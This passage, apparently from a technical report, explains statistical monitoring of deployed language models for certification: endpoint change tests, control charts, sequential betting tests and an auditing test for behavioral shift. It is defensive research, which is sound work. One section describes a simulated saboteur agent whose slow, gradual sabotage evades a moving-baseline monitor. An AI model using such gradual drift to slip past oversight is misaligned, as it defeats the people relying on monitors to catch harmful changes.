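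A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14. However, the checks need log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned. Providers can also make such checks more awkward. Within a single hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. Outside researchers have to accept such restrictions, but a certifier can make access to log probabilities a condition of the certificate.

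Model equality testing is older and compares whole answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and the same number from the service under test. They counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same character or token in the same position. If answers match more often within each collection than between the two, the service probably differs from the reference model. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and counts how often those groups differ as much as the original collections did.

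With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They also found that training a model on code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia, which suggests that a certifier can use harmless prompts to detect a change made for an unrelated purpose.

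| Method | What the tester needs | Hourly checks for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border Input Tracking | Answers only, at the lowest temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing, tuned for small changes | Answers only, at temperature 0 | $67 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | Answers only | $146 | 0.67 |

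The scores in the top and bottom rows come from tests on five models and those in the other two rows from tests on nine, so small differences between the two sets mean little. The differences in cost are too large to be explained by the test setup. In the nine-model tests, log-probability tracking still did slightly better than B3IT.

A certifier that holds a copy of the provider's weights can also use the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025). The certifier takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from its own copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. This test detects a departure from the certified weights even if the service already differed when monitoring began, which a comparison with the service's past behavior would miss.

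### What an alarm leaves open

A change test does not reliably show whether the model got worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between services with the gap in their accuracy on programming problems, and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that gap. Some pairs of services were far apart but had almost the same accuracy, because both services failed nearly every problem in different ways.

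A correctly detected change may also have an innocent cause that gives a certifier nothing to punish. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and adds up the evidence from successive checks. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

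Even when a test compares the service with the right model, a difference doesn't prove that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, such as default system prompts and repetition penalties. Its test first adjusts for a shift that affects all the answers, then looks for individual answers that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. This is meant to catch providers that send only a fraction of requests elsewhere, which the small tests handle badly. If a fault like Anthropic's routing error struck 0.8% of requests at random, a B3IT check of 15 requests would miss it entirely about 89% of the time.

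The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. Suppose the provider loosens a filter that acts only on requests about weapons. The model's response to the letter "x" won't change, so neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking will detect anything, although the behavior rate may have doubled. The certifier therefore can't skip its weekly behavior tests when the change test raises no alarm.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a way to cover more of the system. The provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer along with a record of the weights and settings in use, so any change to them produces a different record. This would catch the loosened filter if it ran inside the protected hardware. The method needs the provider's cooperation and considerable engineering, and it would not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

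If the certifier in the running example sent 8,000 extra prompts after each change, it would add between 7 and 18% to the 104,000 it already sends every year. The lower figure uses the rate from Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability study, which found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. The higher figure uses the B3IT study, whose eight changes work out to about 2.4 per year. These rates come mostly from open models on third-party hosts, so they may not hold for a company serving its own model. The log-probability study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that most of the configurations behind OpenAI's many codes behave almost identically.

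### Changes the provider declares

A provider knows about most of its changes before it makes them, and a certifier can require it to declare them. The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

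This is close to the right rule for a behavioral certificate, because it bases the duty to retest on a change's effect rather than the mere fact of a change. But it is vague about which changes are substantial. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its hiring tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes noticeably. Whether that is substantial depends on how broadly the vendor described its plans at the start, so vendors have a reason to describe them very broadly. Schnurr suggests that regulators add numerical thresholds where they can. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines, and nobody has yet had to apply the rule. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for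 systems under product regulation.

The rule also fits general-purpose chatbots poorly because they usually have no original assessment to compare a change with. The baseline in a behavioral certificate would serve as one.

The United States has developed advance approval further for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes the maker intends, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan without submitting a new application. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, which may well require a new application.

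A certifier could borrow this almost unchanged. In the running example, the plan might let the provider update its filters and system prompt at any time, as long as it first tested each update on 8,000 prompts and logged it. Before releasing new weights, the provider would have to notify the certifier and let it test them. When the change test raised an alarm, the certifier would look for a matching entry in the log. If there was none, it would retest at once and ask the provider for an explanation. It shouldn't assume that the provider is hiding something, since the provider may not know what changed either, as happened at first with Anthropic's server bugs.

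Approving a change in advance doesn't guarantee its results. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how closely to watch them afterward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. The second system is unchanged, but it may now give worse warnings because the scores mean something slightly different. A certifier that tested only the updated system would miss the problem.

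The plan should also measure every update against the original baseline, as the weekly tests do. If it only required each update to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the previous version, five permitted updates could take the model from 0.6% to 1.1%, past its limit.

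## Control charts for a behavior rate

A certifier that tests a model every week must decide each time whether the new count calls for a reaction. Factories have faced the same decision for a century, and they usually make it with a *control chart*, a plot of repeated measurements with bounds that signal when the variation exceeds what chance explains. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces the chart to 1924, when Walter Shewhart turned a series of hypothesis tests into a graph for an AT&T factory.

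Shewhart divided the causes of variation into two kinds. *Common causes* are a constant part of the process. For the certifier, they include the random draw of prompts and the model's random choice of words in each answer. *Special causes* are specific events that can be found and removed, such as a new system prompt or a routing error. The rule is to leave the process alone until the chart gives evidence of a special cause.

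Reacting to common causes, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called "tampering", makes variation worse. If a machinist resets the lathe after every part by the amount the part missed its target, the variance of the parts doubles. A provider that tightened its filters after each week with 16 harmful answers and loosened them after each week with 8 would likewise turn random fluctuation into actual drift.

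### Control limits and specification limits

The bounds on a control chart, called *control limits*, are based on the process itself and show how far the measurements stray when nothing unusual is happening. The 1% limit in the running example is a *specification limit*, which the people affected by the product set to define what is good enough.

A certificate needs both a fixed limit on the rate and a control chart. A model that steadily complies with 1.3% of harmful requests will give about 26 harmful answers a week. A chart drawn from its own history will have bounds near 11 and 41, so it will rarely signal even though the model is in breach all year. The chart can also signal when no harm has been done. If a model improves from 0.6% to 0.1%, its weekly count will fall below the chart's lower bound in about 40% of weeks.

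*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the two questions as separate tests. The first checks whether performance has fallen more than a tolerable amount below its pre-deployment level. The second checks whether performance is below a required minimum, regardless of its earlier level. In the running example, where the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points, the first test checks whether the behavior rate has risen above 0.8%, and the second checks whether it is above 1%.

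### The Shewhart chart

The original chart looks at one measurement at a time. It signals if the measurement falls outside

μ₀ ± *L*σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the baseline mean and standard deviation and *L* is usually 3. For counts of rare events, the Poisson distribution is a good approximation, and its variance equals its mean. SigmaZone's *math details*, the documentation for a statistics package, therefore sets σ₀ to the square root of the average count.

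The certified model averages 12 harmful answers a week, so σ₀ is √12, or 3.46, and the bounds are 1.6 and 22.4. The chart signals a rise at 23 or more. As in the first worked example, a count that high occurs in about 0.3% of weeks at the baseline and 28% at the limit. The baseline figure is more than double the 0.135% that a normal curve would give, because the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail. A certifier that wants an exact false-alarm rate can choose the rate first and calculate the bound from it, which SAS's *CCHART Statement* calls "probability limits".

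The usual way to compare charts is by *average run length*, the average number of measurements before a chart signals. It should be long while the process is unchanged and short after a change. For a Shewhart chart, it is one divided by the chance of a signal at each measurement. Here, that means a false alarm about every 330 weeks on average, or more than six years. If the rate rises to 1%, the average delay is 3.6 weeks. The delay varies a lot, and in about one case in seven the chart will not have signaled after six weeks.

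The chart's upper bound of 22.4 is above the 20 harmful answers that correspond to the limit, so the model can reach its limit while a typical week's count is still below the bound. With more prompts, the bound moves proportionally closer to the average, and at about 3,400 prompts a week it meets the limit. A certifier that wants warning of drift before the model is in breach needs at least that many prompts, or a chart that also uses data from previous weeks.

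### Run rules

The oldest way to give the chart a memory is to look for suspicious patterns inside the bounds. The Western Electric rules of 1956 add three signals to the basic one:

- two out of three consecutive points beyond two standard deviations
- four out of five beyond one standard deviation
- eight in a row on the same side of the center line

Each rule catches some drift that the basic chart would miss, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Chang and Ghafariasl note that this growing risk made the operator's judgment essential, which is awkward for a certifier whose decisions a provider may contest.

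In the running example, two standard deviations above the average means 19 or more harmful answers. Adding the two-out-of-three rule for high counts cuts the average delay at a 1% rate from 3.6 weeks to 2.6, but it makes false alarms more frequent, from one in 330 weeks to one in about 190. The other two rules would add more false alarms.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, gets the shorter delay without the extra false alarms. It adds up how far each count exceeds a reference value *k*, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

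*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's count, and the chart signals when *S*ₜ reaches a bound *h*. A second sum can detect falls in the rate in the same way, but a certifier worried about harmful answers mostly needs the one that detects rises.

The reference value determines which change the chart detects best. The simplest model of drift, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, has the data following one distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterward. In the running example, those are Poisson distributions with means of 12 and 20. The evidence that a count *x* gives for 20 over 12 is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

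*x* ln(20/12) − (20 − 12)

This is zero when *x* is (20 − 12)/ln(20/12), or 15.66. Counts above 15.66 are evidence for 20 and counts below it are evidence for 12, so 15.66 is the right reference value, and *S*ₜ is then a running total of evidence for the change. For normally distributed data, *k* is halfway between the two means by the same reasoning. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university course slides, the resulting chart has the shortest average delay for that shift of any chart with the same false-alarm rate.

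A bound of 8.2 gives about one false alarm in 330 weeks, the same as the Shewhart chart. At a 1% rate, the average delay falls by a full week, to 2.6 weeks. The two-out-of-three rule has the same delay but gives nearly twice as many false alarms.

In this invented series, the true rate rises from 0.6% to 1% after week 5. The last column is for the exponentially weighted moving average chart, which is explained below.

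| Week | Harmful answers (signal at 23) | CUSUM (signal at 8.2) | Moving average (signal at 15.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 18 | 2.3 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 7.7 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 19 | **11.0** | **15.8** |
| 9 | **24** | 19.4 | 17.4 |

No single count in weeks 6 to 8 is unusual, but together the counts push the CUSUM past its bound in week 8, a week before the Shewhart chart signals.

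The certifier can also use the CUSUM to estimate when the change happened. It was last at zero in week 5, so the certifier should check the provider's change log for changes between the week 5 and week 6 tests. The average count since then, about 19, is an estimate of the new level. It is probably a little too high, because the chart is more likely to signal after a run of counts that are high by chance.

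### The exponentially weighted moving average

The third common chart, the EWMA, plots an average that gives older weeks less and less weight:

*E*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁

The average starts at the baseline mean. With λ at 0.2, this week's count has a weight of 20%, last week's 16%, the week before's 12.8%, and so on. A small λ suits small, lasting shifts and a large one suits big jumps, until at λ = 1 the chart becomes a Shewhart chart. After the first few weeks the upper bound settles at

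μ₀ + *L*σ₀ √(λ/(2 − λ))

For the running example, λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938 put it at 15.4. Those settings come from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, which also compares average run lengths for normally distributed measurements:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
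| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA are nearly interchangeable here, and both detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts, and in the running example only slightly. If the rate jumped to 1.5%, it would signal in the first week 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the CUSUM. The textbook suggests running a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart side by side. If a certifier runs only one chart, the CUSUM is probably the best choice, because it is as fast as the EWMA and also gives a likely date for the change.

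When a model has just come back from repair, the certifier can also start the CUSUM at half the bound instead of zero, so that it signals sooner if the repair failed. In the textbook's example, this *head start* cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. If the repair worked, the sum soon drops to zero and the head start has no further effect.

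### Related prompts and related weeks

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, that the weeks are too, and that the certifier knows the baseline exactly. The charts perform very poorly when these assumptions are wrong.

If the certifier rewords each request ten times, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, the weekly standard deviation is about 6.7 instead of 3.5. The bound of 22.4 is only about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so an unchanged model sets off the Shewhart chart about three times a year instead of once in six years. The certifier can make false alarms rare again by estimating the spread from repeated weeks and raising the bound to 32, but the average delay at a 1% rate then grows to roughly eleven weeks. Using separate requests is the better remedy, because a wider bound reduces false alarms without recovering the information lost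 to correlation.

Correlation between weeks is a separate problem. If a busy period on the provider's servers lasts a month, one high week will tend to follow another, and a CUSUM will add the same disturbance several times. Chang and Ghafariasl describe several remedies from industry. The simplest is to keep only one measurement in every *N*, which makes the chart *N* times slower and doesn't always work. Another is to forecast each measurement from the earlier ones and chart the forecast errors, which should be independent if the forecast is good.

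Charting forecast errors is risky for a certificate because the forecast adapts to the drift. Suppose the certifier uses the EWMA above as its forecast and the average count jumps from 12 to 20. The expected error is 8 in the first week, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1, and it keeps shrinking even though the model has not improved. Charting the original counts and calibrating the bound to their correlation would be safer. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) takes this approach when the dependence is uncertain, using simulation or repeated resampling of the baseline data to find the bound that gives the intended false-alarm rate.

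### Seasonal use

Requests to a model change with the calendar. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues list winter flu, public health campaigns and heat waves among the causes of such shifts, and a chatbot presumably gets different requests during school terms than during holidays.

In the earlier example, the model complies with 0.3% of one kind of harmful request and 1.8% of the other. If the riskier kind grows from 20% to 30% of requests every autumn, and the certifier updates its prompts to match, the expected count rises from 12 to 15. The model hasn't changed and is still within its limit, but the weekly chance of a false alarm on the Shewhart chart rises more than tenfold, to 3.3%.

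The certifier can avoid this by calculating two rates from the same answers. The rate on the control chart weights the two kinds of request 80/20 all year, so a change in the mix alone can't move the average. The rate compared with the limit uses the current mix, because that determines how much harm users encounter.

### A poorly estimated baseline

Eight weeks of testing give an average count with a standard error of about 1.2. The table shows how an error of that size affects the Shewhart chart when the true average is 12.

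| Estimated baseline count | Signals at | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 21 | 86 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 12 | 23 | 330 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 13.2 | 25 | 1,460 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

Errors at least this large occur about a third of the time. A provider whose model happened to do well during the baseline period would face almost four times as many false alarms as the certifier intended, and one whose model did badly would get a much more lenient chart.

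Chang and Ghafariasl give the standard industrial guideline as 100 to 125 observations before monitoring begins, which would take about two years at one count a week. *Self-starting* charts estimate the mean and spread as they go, so they can begin at once, but any drift in the early weeks goes into those estimates. The certifier would do better to send far more prompts before it issues the certificate, since the precision of the average depends mostly on the total number of independent prompts.

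It can also widen the bounds to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. The textbook chapter describes a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that resamples the baseline data many times and finds a bound wide enough to keep the intended false-alarm rate with 90% probability. With 100 simulated baseline measurements, the EWMA multiplier *L* rose from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this delayed detection only slightly, though a baseline of eight weeks would need a larger adjustment. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) extends the idea to charts that use a fitted machine-learning model. It refits the model on each resample so that the bounds also account for errors in the fit.

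### Proposals and tests on AI systems

Dolin and colleagues propose a full procedure for medical AI but don't test it. The procedure first checks whether the patients or the relation between symptoms and diagnoses have changed. If so, it tests whether the model's performance has worsened, and then looks for the groups of patients most affected. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The proposal covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and explicitly excludes language models.

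They class control charts as heuristics, useful in practice but without the explicit error guarantees of a hypothesis test. The warning is fair, since the run lengths above depend on the charts' assumptions. But an ordinary test has much the same weakness when a certifier repeats it every week, because the false alarms add up. Sequential tests whose error guarantee covers the whole life of the certificate answer the objection better.

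Şenol (2026) tested CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on language models in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. In 100-turn conversations, the models had to track something that changed at every turn, such as a budget or warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began at the first turn, so accuracy was already falling in the conversations that should have defined normal behavior. For most settings, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms to 5%.

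Şenol then removed the decline by giving the models a correct summary at every turn, and tried to detect deliberate changes in difficulty. A CUSUM with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini raised no false alarms in that model's 12 unchanged conversations, but the same thresholds raised three in 12 on Llama-3 70B. A certifier should therefore be wary of copying thresholds from one provider's model to another's.

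Much of the trouble was a shortage of data. In simulations, a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection only when accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced that to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10 points. A certifier that pools 2,000 prompts a week has far more data, but it can't easily confirm its chart's false-alarm rate by observation. To show with 95% confidence that the weekly false-alarm rate is at most 0.3%, it would need about 1,000 weeks without an alarm on an unchanged model, so in practice it has to rely on calculation and simulation.

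Şenol's results also give a reason to chart the behavior itself rather than a substitute that is easier to measure. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike, so a chart of that similarity would have shown an increasingly stable model. The models in the study are small or old, so stronger ones might not collapse so quickly, but their answers could still be consistent and wrong.

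### Fixed and moving baselines

Monitoring is harder when behavior is supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that each knew some of the answers to 50 questions and learned the rest by asking one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing. Helm and colleagues reduced the agents' responses in each round to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

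When the bounds were fixed using rounds 100 to 300, the chart signaled repeatedly because the agents were learning, as they should. When the bounds were recalculated from the latest 200 rounds, it rarely signaled. The team then made one agent a saboteur that, from round 400, answered more and more of the others' questions with a planted phrase, up to 75% of the time. When the sabotage built up over 10 rounds, the chart with recalculated bounds signaled clearly. When it built up over 800 rounds, the bounds moved with it, and the chart rarely signaled while the other agents' accuracy declined.

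Helm and colleagues prove that this weakness is inherent in the method. Once a lasting shift fills the whole reference window, the chart signals no more often than it did before the shift. In the running example, if the certifier took its baseline from the latest eight weeks and the rate jumped to 1%, the bound would climb every week, and the chart would have roughly a 40% chance of not signaling during those eight weeks. After that, 20 harmful answers would count as normal.

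A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, since a slow adversary can keep each step below the reference value. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline will catch the slow adversary but also signal on legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary. Their proof for moving baselines assumes independent measurements from a stable process, and they acknowledge that their own simulations don't satisfy this assumption.

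The dilemma is milder for a certificate that covers compliance with harmful requests. The right answer to a request for help with a poison seldom changes, so a fixed baseline causes few problems. The dilemma is much more serious for a certificate that covers, say, the accuracy of answers about current tax law, where a model that never changed would soon be wrong. For those questions, the certifier can update the answer key and keep the same baseline error rate. A model will then stay within its bounds only as long as its answers reflect current law.

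## Sequential tests that allow for a tolerance

Any control chart eventually gives a false alarm. This is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a few thousand extra prompts. But a provider that has lost its certificate will want to know how likely a compliant model would have been to lose it too. A *sequential test*, which the certifier may check after every observation and stop at any time, can keep that probability below a chosen limit for the whole life of the certificate.

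### Repeating a 5% test

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis if the tester runs it only once. Suppose the certifier tests every week whether the behavior rate is above the 1% limit, and revokes the certificate if it finds 28 or more harmful answers in 2,000. A model exactly at the limit, which the certificate permits, will reach 28 in about 5% of weeks. It has more than a 90% chance of losing its certificate within a year, and will keep it for about 19 weeks on average.

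Pooling all the answers so far slows this down but doesn't prevent it. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) examined deaths after 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London. They calculated that testing the running death rate against a 15% benchmark after every operation, at the 5% significance level, would give a 17% chance of a false alarm over the series. In an unending series, the chance rises to 100%.

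The certifier could divide the permitted error among the weeks. If each of 52 weekly tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm during the year is at most about 5%. But the certifier would need 36 harmful answers in a single week to act. A model that gives harmful answers 1.5% of the time produces that many in 16% of weeks, so the average delay is more than six weeks. Much of the delay arises because each test ignores evidence from earlier weeks.

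### Wald's test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a better method, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two specific rates of harmful answers, such as 1% and 1.5%. After each answer, it updates a ratio, which is the probability of all the answers so far at the higher rate divided by their probability at the lower rate. A harmful answer is 1.5 times as probable at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 1.5. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.985/0.990, or about 0.995, so it takes about 80 harmless answers to cancel one harmful one.

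The tester sets two thresholds in advance. If α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the permitted chance of a miss, they are approximately

upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α)

With α at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the certifier would declare a breach when the ratio reached 900, declare compliance when it fell to 0.1, and keep testing in between. Poloniecki and colleagues applied the test to the transplant data, comparing death rates of 15% and 20% with α at 5%, and it signaled at operation 56. They note that, strictly speaking, the test ends there because it has no rule for reversing a decision.

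The lower threshold is awkward for a continuous certificate because the provider can change the model the day after the test finds compliance. One solution is to restart the test on a schedule, as *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* did for hospitals at the beginning of each year. Another is to drop the lower threshold and let the test run until it finds a breach or the certificate expires. The upper threshold is then 1/α, or 1,000 in this example.

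### Testing by betting

Wald's ratio can also be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each prompt, that the answer will be harmful. The odds are 99 to 1, which is fair if the true rate is 1%. If the gambler stakes about 0.5% of their current wealth each time, a harmful answer multiplies it by 1.5 and a harmless one by 0.995, the same factors as in Wald's test.

For a model at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.995, which equals 1. For a model below the limit, it is less than 1. The gambler therefore cannot make money on average from a compliant model, so large winnings are evidence of a breach. The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

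The certifier signals when the wealth reaches 1/α. *Ville's inequality*, proved by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, limits how often a compliant model can cause this:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is because no rule for when to stop can produce an average profit from bets that are fair or worse. If the gambler always stopped on reaching 1,000, and did so against more than one compliant model in 1,000, the average final wealth would be more than 1, which would be a profit.

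The inequality holds at all times simultaneously, so the certifier can check after each answer or once a month, and can extend the test because the result looks close, without raising the false-alarm rate above α. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, trace the approach to Wald and Herbert Robbins. They also cite a proof that, in a formal sense, comparing such a process with 1/α is the only way to build a sequential test that no other test improves on.

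The guarantee needs fewer assumptions than the control charts do. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves it for a revocation rule that fires at 1/α, assuming only that the chance of a harmful event, given everything that has happened before, never exceeds the reference rate. The observations don't have to be independent.

Reworded versions of one request can violate even this condition, because the model's answers to them are correlated. The certifier should then bet once per family of prompts, on the share of harmful answers in that family. The imperfect grader described earlier also makes a model at the 1% limit appear to have a rate of about 1.4%, so the certifier has to either set the odds for 1.4% or have people check the flagged answers before betting on them.

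### How many prompts it takes

The time to a signal depends on how fast the wealth grows. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, give the general approximation for small α:

number of observations ≈ ln(1/α)/*g*

where *g* is the average increase in the logarithm of the wealth at each observation. If the true rate is *p*, the limit is *L* and the gambler has tuned the bets to *p*, then

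*g* = *p* ln(*p*/*L*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *L*))

With a 1% limit and a true rate of 1.5%, *g* is about 0.0011. Since ln(1,000) is 6.9, the test needs about 6,300 prompts on average, or just over three weeks at 2,000 a week. At a true rate of 3%, *g* is 0.0132 and the test needs about 525 prompts, or less than two days. The real averages are slightly higher because the last harmful answer usually pushes the wealth past 1,000. The number of prompts needed also varies widely by chance. At a true rate of 1.5%, roughly one test in seven would need more than 10,000.

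A test with a fixed sample size and the same α would need about 9,000 prompts for a 90% chance of catching a model at 1.5%, so the sequential test saves only a modest number of prompts on a small breach. It saves many more on a serious breach, because the fixed test would still send all 9,000 prompts to a model at 3%.

The certifier doesn't know the true rate in advance, so it can't tune the bets perfectly. It can instead divide the initial wealth among several gamblers who expect different rates, and add up their wealth as they bet. The total is still an e-process. The table gives the approximate average number of prompts for four strategies, with α at 0.001.

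| How the certifier bets | True rate 1.5% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything tuned to 1.5% | 6,300 | 950 |
| Everything tuned to 3% | May never signal | 525 |
| Half on each | 6,900 | 580 |
| Spread evenly over rates from 1% to 100% | 11,000 | 800 |

Betting too aggressively is the worse mistake. A gambler who expects a rate of 3% stakes so much on each prompt that they lose money if the true rate is 1.5%. Dividing the wealth in half requires only about 10% more prompts. The last row is close to the rule in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, which gives equal weight to evenly spaced rates between the reference rate and 100%. This is safe but wasteful here, because it bets most of the wealth on rates such as 40% or 70%. A certifier that mainly worries about rates between 1% and 5% should put most of its bets there.

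### An auditing test for changed behavior

The gambler can also learn from earlier answers, as long as each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of betting to test whether a model's behavior has moved too far from a baseline. One of the test's two intended users is a regulator that has certified a model and wants to check, with only API access, that it still behaves like the certified version.

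Their test gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity, and compares the distribution of scores from the baseline model with that from the current one. The hypotheses are

H₀: distance ≤ ε and H₁: distance > ε

where ε is the tolerance. With ε at 0, the test looks for any change at all. Comparing whole distributions can expose changes that an average hides, such as a few extremely toxic answers offset by many slightly milder ones.

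A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance between the two models is the largest average difference between their φ outputs that any network of the permitted kind can produce.

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained network.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the answers. Call the baseline's score *b* and the current model's score *b*′.
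3. Multiply the wealth by the *betting score*, (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′))/e^ε.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far, so that it bets better next time, and return to step 2.

Dividing by e^ε allows for the tolerance. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. The certifier needs the baseline model's answers throughout, so it has to keep a working copy of that model or store a large set of its answers at certification and use each one once.

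**Toxicity experiments.** Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families) on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. They compared each version with the original in 48 runs of up to 2,000 prompts each, using α = 0.05. For Llama 3, the test detected a change in even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it detected larger changes with fewer prompts.

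To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts per model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a separate comparison, their test gave one false alarm in 72 runs, while an ordinary test repeated after every batch of 25 prompts gave four. These counts are too small to show much by themselves, so the assurance that false alarms stay rare comes mainly from the proof.

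In the second experiment, they trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic. The most toxic, whose training tasks included detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

Richter and colleagues tested these versions with a range of tolerances. The lowest, ε = 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including temperature. The highest, ε = 0.076, was the distance to the version trained to refuse less. With up to 4,000 prompts a run, the test detected all five versions every time at the low tolerances. As ε approached a version's own distance from the original, the test detected that version less often, as it should.

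At two tolerance values, three of 24 runs of the test flagged one version even though its estimated distance was within ε. This could easily be chance, since a test with a true 5% false-alarm rate gives three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. But the estimated distance may also have been too low, because for some versions the estimates kept rising until the researchers had used the whole set of prompts. A certificate that states "ε = 0.0038" would therefore also have to specify the network, its training and the amount of data used for the estimate.

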